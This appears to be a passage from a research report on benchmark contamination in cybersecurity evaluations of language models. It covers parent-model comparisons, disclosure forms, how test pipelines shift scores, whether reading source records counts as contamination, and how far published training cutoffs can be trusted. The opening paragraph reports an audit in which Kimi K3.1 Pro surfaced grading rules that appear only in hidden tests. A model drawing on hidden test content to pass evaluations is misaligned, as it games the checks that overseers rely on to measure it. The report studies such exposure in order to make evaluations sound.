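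Qin and colleagues repeated another team's search for hidden grading rules, using Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that had finished post-training. They ran it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical computer tasks with tests that the model can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the permitted range of each voice, which appears only in the hidden tests. During normal work it mentioned possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, although an automatic judge made these counts. Multiple-choice tests have no comparable rules, so this method is of little use for knowledge benchmarks.

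None of these audits of finished models covered a dedicated security benchmark. Islam and colleagues tested machine learning and finance questions. The continuation test included MMLU, but Qin and colleagues do not report a separate result for MMLU's 100 Computer Security questions. Web searches for test items, such as Reddy M and Karmakar's search or a web-overlap check on cryptography questions, can show only that the items were exposed online.

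Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point for MiST-8B, is public, so anyone could run the continuation test on it with public security benchmarks such as CTIBench and SecEval. The results would give some evidence about the pre-training data that MiST couldn't filter. The test wasn't possible for MiST-32B because no base version of Qwen3-32B was public at the time. That leaves weaker checks, such as option guessing and comparison with the parent model.

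## Using exposed benchmarks and disclosing it

An audit can show that a model has seen a benchmark but cannot rule out exposure. Angulo and colleagues point out that every check for contamination during training needs either the training data or an assumption about how memorised text affects a model's answers. Using newer questions requires trusting the developer's stated training cutoff, and using private ones requires trusting that nobody has stored them. A team that waits for a benchmark proven to be uncontaminated will therefore never have a baseline.

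A team can instead run the exposed public tests, rely only on comparisons that exposure distorts little, and publish what it knows about the exposure. This suits many teams because they mainly want to know whether a round of training helped, and the difference between two scores matters more for that than either score. A difference between two unrelated models is not enough, because they were trained on different data and a five-point gap may only mean that one was trained on the test.

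### Comparing a model with its parent

A security model usually starts as a copy of a general one, its parent, and inherits whatever the parent memorised. If both take the same test, part of the inflation appears in both scores and drops out of the difference. As before, let c be the share of leaked questions, a the accuracy without exposure and m the accuracy on leaked questions. If the added training leaves c unchanged,

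observed gain = (1 − c) × (change in a) + c × (change in m)

The inflation cancels completely if the model improves as much on the leaked questions as on the others. Usually it has less room to improve on the leaked questions, so the observed gain is a little smaller than the true gain. The table shows four invented cases, where the true gain is the change in *a*.

| What happens | Parent's score | Score after training | Observed gain | True gain |
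|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the questions leaked to the parent. a rises from 60% to 70%, m stays at 90% | 66.0 | 74.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| The same leak, but a stays at 60%. The added text holds the records behind another fifth of the questions, and the model now gets 90% of those right | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Four-fifths leaked to the parent, m stays at 98%. a rises from 60% to 70% | 90.4 | 92.4 | 2.0 | 10 |
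| A fifth leaked to the parent. a stays at 60%, but m rises from 60% to 75% | 60.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Only the first comparison comes close to the truth.

Fine-tuning a model on data that contains test questions is a problem. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes a search for benchmark questions in open post-training datasets. One of these, Primus-Reasoning, had exact matches for 83% of CTIBench's CVE-to-weakness questions and 33% of its multiple-choice questions. Primus-Reasoning's developers had built it from CTIBench tasks and disclosed this. A model trained on it can't be fairly compared on those tasks with the model it was fine-tuned from.

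Teams can avoid this by keeping the test material out of the added training, as Ovadia and colleagues did with the CVE records behind two CTIBench tasks. *CHERRY* (2026) compares a 1.8-billion-parameter model with its base version on 500 security questions held out of the added training. The base model scored 57.4%, and the trained one beat it by about 5.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. The paper calls the set provably uncontaminated, but holding the questions out doesn't show whether the base model had already seen them. The comparison is still useful because both versions share any earlier exposure.

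When the parent's score is already near the maximum, a large improvement may barely raise it, as in the third row of the table. High scores also leave less room for contamination to inflate them, which may be why smaller models gained more from contamination than larger ones in a case reported in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024).

Contamination in a base model can also have little visible effect until the model is trained further. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave four small Qwen and Gemma models another 25 billion tokens of pre-training, with five copies of a maths test and a programming test near the start. They also trained matching models without the tests. By the end of pre-training, the contaminated models had almost no advantage. After both sets of models went through the same clean post-training, the contaminated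 ones scored higher, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. The advantage was limited to the leaked tests after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it partly extended to similar tests that had not leaked, so some of it was real ability.

Other experiments found different effects of fine-tuning. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), extensive fine-tuning on programming tasks erased the effect of a leak in GPT-2. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower the test score, depending on how contaminated the pre-training data was. None of these experiments used security questions. If fine-tuning brings back the effect of a leak, that could plausibly explain a 3-point gain over the parent model, but it is very unlikely to explain a 20-point gain.

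The parent model may also score badly because the prompt doesn't suit it. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares medical models with their parents and finds that the benefit of medical training looks much larger when researchers tune the prompt only for the medical model and ignore statistical error. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning the prompt for each model. A more thorough remedy, "train-before-test", trains both models on the same task data before testing them. However, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the results can depend heavily on the training data, and in specialised fields experts would have to write it.

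### What to report with the score

Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form with four fields. Each score needs its own form, even on the same benchmark, because a model may look up the answers in one run and not in another. Comparing a model with its parent therefore requires two forms.

- *Strata* gives the results for each group of questions, with the number of questions and a margin of error.
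- *Elicitation budget* describes the effort allowed: the test software and its version, the limit on computation, the number of attempts and how the tester chose among them.
- *Contamination controls* has one entry for each of the five types. The options are controlled, not controlled, unknown and not applicable.
- *Regeneration* states whether others can produce new questions by a published procedure.

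"Unknown" is a valid answer, but the tester should give a reason: nobody outside the developer could check, the tester could have checked but didn't, or the information is confidential. Readers can then tell whether the gap was avoidable.

The example below fills in the form for a hypothetical run on CTIBench's CVE-to-weakness questions. A team has further trained an open model on security text and tests the result on its own machines. The original model's developer has published neither the training data nor a cutoff date.

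| Field | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Reported | Score, margin of error and number of questions for each common weakness type, with the groups fixed before scoring |
| Elicitation budget | Reported | Named software and version, no solved examples, at most 2,048 tokens per answer, one attempt |
| Direct | Unknown (nobody outside can check) | The team filtered its own training text but can't search the parent's |
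| Derivative | Not controlled | The NVD records behind the questions are public |
| Temporal | Unknown (nobody outside can check) | The weakness types were public by June 2024, and the parent has no stated cutoff |
| Distributional | Unknown (not checked) | The team didn't test altered versions of the questions |
| Acquired | Not applicable | The model had no tools, files or network access |
| Regeneration | Fixed set | AthenaBench's program can build similar questions from newer records |

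This record stops readers from mistaking the team's filter for a guarantee about the parent, though it doesn't make the score any less contaminated. People may still write "controlled" without evidence, and Angulo and colleagues supply a program that flags some of these claims. It flags their own printed example, a genomics test that lists acquired contamination as controlled although nobody monitored whether the model had left its test environment. Under their rules, that entry should be "unknown".

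Current practice falls well short of the form. Two outside coders examined 41 documents: system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 that qualified, 92% mentioned the effort allowed in some way, but only 13% stated it fully, and 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination. No document covered all five types, and none of the twelve system cards gave full details on any item.

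The coders' median agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.21, while one coder who repeated some of the work agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.84. Part of the gap comes from how kappa corrects for chance. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same rating 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because nearly every rating was "absent" and chance alone would produce that much agreement. The disagreement about strata and acquired contamination was more serious. Of the 18 remaining disputes about the acquired type, 10 were over whether it applied at all.

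The form can still be useful to the person who ran the test. The coders had to infer the setup from documents written for other purposes, whereas a tester knows which software ran and for how long. But the tester has to decide whether the acquired type applies. Angulo and colleagues have since written a stricter rule for this decision, which nobody has tested. Two teams with identical precautions might fill in the form differently, so the explanations are more informative than the labels, and it would be a mistake to rank developers by their number of "controlled" entries until someone tests the rule.

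### How far the test setup moves scores

Details of the setup can matter more than contamination. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They first tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four security models with each benchmark's original settings, reconstructing them where the release was incomplete. They then repeated the tests with uniform settings, keeping the same questions and answer keys.

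The table gives the average over the ten models. In the last column, which compares the two rankings, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the order tended to reverse. RedSage-Bench is a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the makers of the RedSage security model.

| Benchmark | Original settings (%) | Uniform settings (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
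| MMLU Computer Security | 68.8 | 83.0 | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 39.3 | 71.4 | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 72.7 | 88.2 | 0.65 |
| CTIBench | 45.7 | 47.0 | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0 | 58.3 | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4 | 92.3 | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2 | 84.6 | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 59.8 | 81.9 | 0.50 |

Many of the largest score changes come from failures in the evaluation itself. CyberMetric's prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X is the chosen letter. Foundation-Sec, a security model, left 490 of 500 answers blank and scored 1.0%. With uniform settings, it scored 85.2%. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. The scoring script searched the resulting error messages for answer letters and produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

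Answer extraction can also inflate a score. The original script for CTIBench's CVE-to-weakness task leaves out answers it can't parse. It parsed only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting every question gives 0.2%, and the uniform settings give 70.9%.

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU Computer Security, the security model Primus-Nemotron came first with 87%, while GPT-5.4 scored 74%. Under uniform settings, Primus-Nemotron scored 76% and dropped to eighth, while GPT-5.4 scored 87%. Anyone who saw only the first result could have concluded that security training lets a model outperform a leading general model.

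Testers can reasonably disagree with the uniform settings, such as how they handle partial credit. Berriche and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between runs of the same test. They also used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' answers on nearly all the tasks and agreed 99.6% of the time, so the choice of grader probably made little difference.

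The effects are much smaller when nothing breaks. On CyberMetric, switching from always choosing the most probable token to random sampling changed the scores of eight of the ten models by 3 points or less. On AthenaBench's task of naming attack techniques, the median gap between the best and worst of three prompting styles was 7 points, though one model's gap reached 40.

These ordinary effects are about as large as many estimates of contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim measured contamination effects of up to 4 points after post-training. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), deliberate and intensive contamination raised MMLU scores by about 5 to 19 points. A breakdown can move a score by 80 points or more, but it is easier to notice, since a capable model that scores 1% has obviously not been tested properly. A contaminated score looks normal, and better settings don't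 correct it. It makes sense to fix the setup first, because a prompt effect of seven points would hide a three-point gain from contamination.

Using the same settings for parent and descendant doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The CyberMetric prompt that made Foundation-Sec return blank answers worked for Llama 3.3, which scored 91.6%. If a prompt worked for a parent but not for its descendant, security training would appear to have destroyed the model's knowledge. The audit didn't include the security models' own parents, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A team can check for the problem by reporting the share of blank and unreadable answers for both models.

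Published documentation often leaves testers to guess at a benchmark's settings. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks. Of the 72, the documentation omitted 36, and another 8 were inconsistent with the released code or between released examples. They recommend a "pipeline card" for every task, with the exact prompt, the generation settings, the code that extracts and scores answers, and how unreadable answers are treated. They also advise testers to keep the raw answers, so that others can rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the model, and to recheck answer keys regularly. Their automated check confirmed errors in 238 of 998 suspicious questions. A score on an exposed benchmark needs both the pipeline card and the disclosure form, because the card doesn't cover contamination and the form doesn't cover unreadable answers.

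## Does reading the source document count as contamination?

The disclosure form for the hypothetical CTIBench run listed derivative contamination as "not controlled" because the NVD records behind the questions are public. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw in the test.

Angulo and colleagues treat reading the source document as contamination. They write that a benchmark built on public evidence is "contaminated upon creation", because a model can retrieve the answers without doing the reasoning the questions require.

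The opposing view is that a knowledge test is meant to measure what a model has learned from such documents. On this view, reading them is no more cheating than a student reading the textbook before an exam. Researchers seldom argue for this at length, but many act on it. When Ovadia and colleagues prepared the training text for MiST, they removed the CVE records behind two CTIBench tasks but kept the CWE and ATT&CK catalogues, which are the source of most of CTIBench's multiple-choice questions.

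### The item and its source

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching web-scale text, sorts leaked benchmark questions into three types: those that appear with their answers exactly as in the benchmark, those that appear with the answer given in ordinary prose, and those that appear without an answer. All three expose a model to the benchmark item itself. A source document instead exposes it to text that contains the answer, before anyone has asked the question.

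Angulo and colleagues distinguish exposure to a benchmark item from exposure to its source by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have kept a translated SecBench question off a forum, so a model that read the question there was exposed to the item. A model that read the textbook behind the question was exposed only to the source, because it could have read the textbook even if the benchmark were private.

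This rule gives an odd result for questions made from databases. A CVE-to-CWE item is an NVD record with the weakness type hidden. Keeping the benchmark private would not have kept that record out of the training data, so under the rule, training on it counts as exposure to the source. But the record contains both the question's text and its answer, and a model can memorise that pair as easily as a leaked item. A tester should therefore treat exposure to the source as seriously as a leak for these questions.

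### One vulnerability, two questions

CVE-2018-15506, the flaw in the media program BubbleUPnP, can serve as the basis for two different questions:

1. Which product does CVE-2018-15506 affect?
2. Which CWE weakness type fits this description? (The description follows, and the answer is CWE-611.)

What each question measures depends on whether the record is older or newer than the model's training cutoff.

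| Question | Record newer than the cutoff | Record older than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | Only whether the model admits that it doesn't know | Whether the model remembers a public fact |
| Which weakness type? | Whether the model can apply what it knows about CWE to a new case | Either that skill or memory of the published label |

If the record is newer than the model's training cutoff, the model can't answer the first question from memory, so a wrong answer doesn't measure its knowledge of security. The second question still works, because the model has probably read about CWE-611 elsewhere and can recognise it in the description. If the record is older than the cutoff, the first question works as intended, but the second becomes ambiguous.

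A clean test of factual knowledge must therefore use facts that predate the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. Its questions must be private or newer than those cutoffs, and they can't just be reworded versions of old ones. A clean test of applied skill can use new records.

This changes the verdict on AthenaBench's 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which Alam and colleagues published in November 2025. The questions fail a check of their sources' dates because they draw largely on long-published standards and catalogues. But a knowledge test needs new questions about mostly old facts, and these qualify for any model whose training data ended before they were published.

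When a tester has only old records, mistakes in the NVD can help separate skill from memory. Mosievskiy reviewed 100 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the NVD had chosen different weakness types, and judged the model's choice clearly better in 72 and the NVD's in 3. Some NVD labels were plainly wrong, such as cross-site scripting for an obvious SQL injection. A model that repeats such a mistake has probably memorised the record. Repeating a label that is merely too general is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model can learn that such labels are common in the NVD without remembering any one record.

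### How earlier researchers separated questions from facts

The same problem had already come up in closed-book question answering, where a model has to answer general-knowledge questions without looking anything up. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test and training questions in three datasets. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions per dataset and found that 28% to 34% had a near-duplicate in the training set. For example, one test question was "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its near-duplicate began "who does max voice".

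They then scored models separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and on new questions with new answers. These are the results for Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine queries:

| Model (exact answers, %) | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
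| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, searches Wikipedia | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART's overall score of 26.5% came almost entirely from questions it had already been trained on. Part of the drop may be because the last group was harder, since Lewis and colleagues expected it to contain fewer common answers. They counted repeated questions and answers as overlap, but not facts that might appear in a model's pre-training text, which is the only place a closed-book model can get them.

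A security tester could divide CVE-to-CWE items in a similar way. Most new vulnerabilities belong to a few common weakness types, so even a new item usually has a familiar answer. A high overall score can hide near-total failure on the rare types. Mosievskiy's keyword classifier did well overall, but its F1 score was only 0.45 when all 205 weakness types counted equally.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 team searched for overlap between benchmarks and the training data, and flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension tests. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers, so they concluded that the model had gained only background information. That is reasonable for reading comprehension, where the prompt includes the passage anyway, but less reassuring for a security question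 asked without its source, because a memorised passage may supply the whole answer.

*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, makes a similar defence. Models may have trained on the papers, but the questions require them to find and combine evidence from across a long document. It also reports that even GPT-5 scored only 68.2% on its main measure and that newer models did not consistently do better. These scores are weak evidence, because a hard test can still be easier for a model that has seen the papers.

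### Reading a source is not the same as knowing it

If training on a document guaranteed correct answers about it, a test of public facts would show only which documents a model had seen. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) checked whether training has this effect. They trained BART on Wikipedia passages, then blanked out words in the passages and asked it to restore them. Next, they trained it on some questions about the passages and tested it on others.

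BART restored 87.3% of the blanks with 20 passages, 34.3% with 1,094, and 3.9% with 6,020. Even when it had few enough passages to retain most of the facts, it failed most of the exam questions. It did better when trained to produce the relevant passage along with the answer, which suggests that some of the knowledge was there but hard to retrieve.

A modern model would remember far more than BART, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over, but the test design does. A tester could blank out "BubbleUPnP" in the CVE description, see whether the model restores it, and then ask a new question about the flaw. A model that can fill in the blank but can't answer the question has memorised the text without learning much from it.

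### What CTIBench shows

CTIBench offers some direct evidence on security questions. For its CVE-to-CWE task, Alam and colleagues compared the models' performance on vulnerabilities from 2024, after the models' cutoffs, with their performance on an older set from before the cutoffs. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the older set, though they should have done better on it if they had been recalling published labels.

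However, the older set may be harder. Mosievskiy trained a small classifier without either set, and it scored 75.6% on the newer set and about 72% on the older one. Recall could therefore have raised the language models' scores on the older set by a few points, though probably not much more, without showing up in the comparison.

The result was different when GPT-4 had to name the group behind an attack. It was right about 18 of the 31 reports from before its cutoff (58%) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42%). Alam and colleagues infer that memory plays some part, but the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so the 16-point gap could easily be chance. Recall is still more plausible here than in the CWE task, since a well-known attack often has a published culprit.

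### Hard cases

A question that tests a skill draws on rules and a case, and the model should know the rules but not have seen the case. CTIBench asks for severity ratings under version 3 of CVSS because version 4 came out only in November 2023 and some of the models might not have learned it. Asking a model to rate a new vulnerability under version 4 would have tested whether it knew the standard, so a low score would have been weak evidence that it judged severity badly. The tester can include the rules in the prompt, but then the question partly tests reading comprehension.

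A model whose training ended before MITRE split "Defense Evasion" may recognise the behaviour but give the old name. The tester can accept both names, or use only the parts of ATT&CK that haven't changed since the earliest training cutoff among the models tested. In CTIBench, models generally did better on CWE questions than on ATT&CK ones, which Alam and colleagues attribute to ATT&CK changing more often. Obscurity may also play a part, since the 293 questions that all five models missed tended to concern countermeasures and attackers' tools.

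CTIBench has a question about lists of permitted inputs whose reference answer is, oddly, "Assume all input is malicious", a phrase from CWE. A model that gives this answer has recalled the phrase, which is contamination even on a generous view of knowledge tests. But overlap in wording doesn't always inflate a score. The GPT-3 team found that their training data included some web pages used to write PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3's score fell by 3 points when they left out the 29% of questions with overlapping text. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the overlapping questions were easier, though they couldn't prove it. Security testers could also check whether a small model's score drops as much as a large one's.

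One product can have a series of nearly identical flaws, so a CVE record from after the training cutoff can closely match one from before it. Mosievskiy notes that an earlier classifier, V2W-BERT, reached 94% to 97% accuracy when its developers split old CVEs at random, which often put similar records in both the training and test sets. Testers should remove new records that closely match older ones, as well as duplicates within the new set.

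### What each side can reply

Those who count source exposure as contamination can argue that people read too much into knowledge scores. A model that remembers the weakness type of every CVE up to 2025 may look like a good analyst and still misclassify one published tomorrow. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend questions that no single document answers. A question about the BubbleUPnP flaw might describe how an attacker makes the server open a network connection, captures the login exchange and cracks the password offline. The model would then have to name the CWE weakness, which is in the CVE record, and the technique for the cracking, which is in ATT&CK.

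Defenders of knowledge tests can reply that this question measures something else. If the model fails, the tester can't tell whether it lacked a fact or couldn't connect two facts it had. Defenders can also point out that security training consists largely of reading sources. If all such reading counted as contamination, no before-and-after comparison could show that a model had learned facts.

Testers can resolve much of the dispute by stating what the score is supposed to show, since Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only relative to the ability claimed. Reading ATT&CK is legitimate study for a test of whether a model knows the ATT&CK catalogue, but reading the test records beforehand contaminates a test of whether it can classify new vulnerabilities. Of the 38 documents Angulo and colleagues audited, only 11% mentioned whether the source material was public, and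 none covered it fully.

Even for a pure knowledge claim, any training on source documents has to be broad. A benchmark tests a few facts from a large subject, and its score represents the whole subject only if the model was trained no more heavily on those facts than on the rest. For a claim about ATT&CK, training on the whole catalogue meets that condition, but training only on the pages behind the questions doesn't, even if the model never sees the questions. If a team trains a model on all of ATT&CK and CWE and then reports a higher score on questions from them, it has shown that the model has learned more about those catalogues, but not that it has learned more about network security or cryptography.

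## Can published training cutoffs be relied on?

To tell whether a question is post-cutoff, a tester needs the right cutoff date for the model, and that date nearly always comes from the developer. Most developers of commercial models publish one, but the published dates don't all mean the same thing, and for some models OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a later date in another document. A tester who uses the earlier date may count a question as new when the model was trained on it.

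### What the developers publish

OpenAI gives one training cutoff for each model, precise to the day. Anthropic gives cutoffs to the month, and lists two for many models. Google lists a knowledge cutoff for each Gemini model. Practice varies more among developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from a reply in *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and its pages on individual models, such as *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Opus 5*.

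| Model | Stated date | Precision | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Day | Knowledge cutoff |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | Day | Knowledge cutoff |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Month | Knowledge cutoff |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Month | Both "reliable knowledge cutoff" and "training data cutoff" |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Month | Both, as for Fable 5.1 |
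| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | Month | "Trained on data up until" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | Month | Reliable knowledge cutoff |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | Month | Training data cutoff |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | Month | Reliable knowledge cutoff |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | Month | "Trained on data up until" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Month | Cutoff, as recorded by Arjmandi |
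| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | Month | Cutoff, as recorded by Jang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | None found by Jang and colleagues | None | None |

A tester should read a month as its last day, since "June 2026" allows for data from 30 June.

Anthropic's overview refers readers to its Transparency Hub for training data cutoffs, but the Hub's descriptions of the training data for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give no date (Anthropic, 2026). The pages on individual models are a better place to look.

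### "Knowledge cutoff" and "training data cutoff"

Anthropic defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff, which is the date of the newest training data, can be later. Anthropic lists the two dates as three months apart for Opus 4.5 and five months apart for Haiku 4.5.

A gap like this is expected because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose NIST published a CVE record in June 2025. If a model's training data ended in July, the data would include few of the later articles about the record, so the model would have little information about June 2025 in general. But the data could still include the record itself, which answers the test question.

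The date through which a model's knowledge is reliable is useful for judging whether it can discuss recent events, but a contamination check requires the last date on which any data entered training, at any stage. OpenAI doesn't specify on its model page which of these dates its "knowledge cutoff" is.

The difference changes some of the counts given earlier for KEX-bench and AthenaBench. Jang and colleagues used Haiku 4.5's reliable date, February 2025. That makes three of the KEX-bench CVEs new to the model, but two of them came out in spring 2025, so only one is new under the July date. Correcting the date for Haiku 4.5 alone cuts the number of post-cutoff attempts from 16 to 12 in each test setting. AthenaBench's vulnerability records run from January to July 2025, so under the July date none is post-cutoff for Haiku 4.5. CSEBenchmark, published in April 2025, also becomes exposed.

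Jang and colleagues used May 2025 as the training cutoff for Opus 4.6, but the help page gives August. The later date rules out the two months of AthenaBench records that had seemed usable for that model.

Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, but the company's developer documentation has listed that as the model's reliable date and January 2026 as its training data cutoff. When two official pages disagree, the tester should use the later date, whichever page it's on.

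### Later dates in the EU's disclosure forms

The EU's AI Act is useful for checking cutoffs. Its Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The template for the summary, published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has a field for the "Latest date of data acquisition/collection for model training" and another for the "period of data collection" of any web crawler.

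Three of the completed forms can be compared with the dates in the developers' documentation: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Documented cutoff | Latest collection date in the EU form | End of web crawl | On the EU market |
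|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | February 2026 | December 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 | May 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

In all three cases, the developer collected some data after the documented cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference is 98 days. AthenaBench's rate is more than nine usable vulnerability records a day, so about 900 questions could be based on records from that period and appear new even though the model may have seen those records in training.

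A 30-day buffer would not have been enough for GPT-6 Astra, and for Opus 5 it would have run out at the end of June. Arjmandi was luckier with GPT-5.5, because the study's eligibility date, 2 March 2026, is just after the February date that OpenAI later gave in its form.

A form and a model page can give different dates without contradicting each other, because a developer may state the cutoff of its pre-training data and then add newer material in post-training. OpenAI's crawler stopped in May, so data added between then and 6 August probably came from elsewhere. The form lists sources including data from partners, synthetic text, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' settings), and tasks that OpenAI and its vendors created, some with experienced professionals. Little of this is likely to contain July's vulnerability records word for word. But a contractor who wrote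 security exercises in July could easily have worked from those records, and a tester who typed private questions into ChatGPT that month may have added them to the training data.

The text can also be much older than its acquisition date. A developer that licensed an archive of old magazines in July would have to give July as the date.

Anthropic's form is harder to explain this way because the crawl ran until July. The form doesn't state how much of the July material went into Opus 5, or at which stage. The training text included prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, so the form covers more than pre-training.

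However, some evidence supports the May cutoff on the model page. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced part of the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 5 in its apps. These instructions describe events of June and July 2026 and place them after the model's "training-data cutoff". All of these statements could be true if the later data was a small amount of material about other things, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

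The date in the form is the better one to use for a contamination check, because a document can't be newer than the day the developer acquired it. However, OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August. Taken literally, this sets no limit for the rest of the data, but since OpenAI was answering a question about the latest date, it presumably means that it collected nothing later.

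### How much the law reveals

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these forms and grades them using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). On its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, the lab counts 80 published forms and 46 models that seem to need a form but for which it found none.

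Several models that appear in security studies are missing, including Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. DeepSeek-V4, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 all have forms. Neither list includes a Qwen or Kimi model, which is unfortunate for teams that use Qwen as the base for security training.

Having a form doesn't guarantee a precise date. In its notes on GPT-5.5, the AI Accountability Lab objects that the latest collection date isn't exact and that the form doesn't indicate whether training continues on newer data. The second problem matters more here because a tester can treat "February 2026" as the last day of that month, but can't adjust for undisclosed later training.

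California's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires dates. Developers must state the "time period during which the data in the datasets were collected", note if collection is ongoing, and say when they first used the datasets. They don't have to give a single final cutoff for the model, so a tester would have to work that out from the datasets' dates.

For the newest models, a tester may as well use the release date as the cutoff, as Hou and colleagues did. For GPT-6 Astra, this excludes 28 more days of material than using the date in the EU form would. For Opus 5, it excludes almost no extra material, because data collection continued into the month of release. The release date is also easier to verify.

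### One name, several versions

A release date protects against contamination only if the model stays the same. Developers sometimes replace the model behind a name, and the replacement may have newer training data. To prevent this, OpenAI offers "snapshots", fixed versions that a tester can request by name. In Arjmandi's study, a request for GPT-5.5 returned a version with a date in its name, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists one snapshot, with no date in its name. OpenAI promises in its documentation that snapshots stay consistent, but a tester couldn't detect a change from the name.

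OpenAI's EU form adds to the uncertainty. It states that its disclosures about the "types and quantities" of training data also apply to all later releases in the model's life cycle, but it doesn't say whether the collection date does too.

Open-weight models are safer in this respect, because a tester can download the files and keep them. The tester loses that advantage when another company runs the model. Arjmandi reached DeepSeek V3.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosting companies. The study used one fixed host, DeepInfra, for its scored runs, but the script that verified the model's identity at first checked OpenRouter's default host. The check could have passed on one copy of the model while the study tested another. Arjmandi found the mistake and changed the script to check DeepInfra.

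### Models with no published date

When a developer publishes no cutoff, as with Kimi K2.5, unofficial lists online may still give one. A date listed without a source could be a developer's statement, a guess or the model's own output about its cutoff.

A model's own output is the least reliable source for its cutoff date. In the forum thread, a user reported that GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. Another user replied that the documented date was 1 December 2025 and that models are bad at describing themselves. DeepSeek gave three different cutoff dates in response to Arjmandi's script.

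A developer collects most of the training text before the model exists, so that text describes earlier models, and the model tends to repeat those descriptions. The cutoff it gives for itself is therefore likely to be too early. This is the dangerous direction for an error, because a tester who believed a stated cutoff of June 2024 would treat as new well over a year of vulnerability records that the model had been exposed to.

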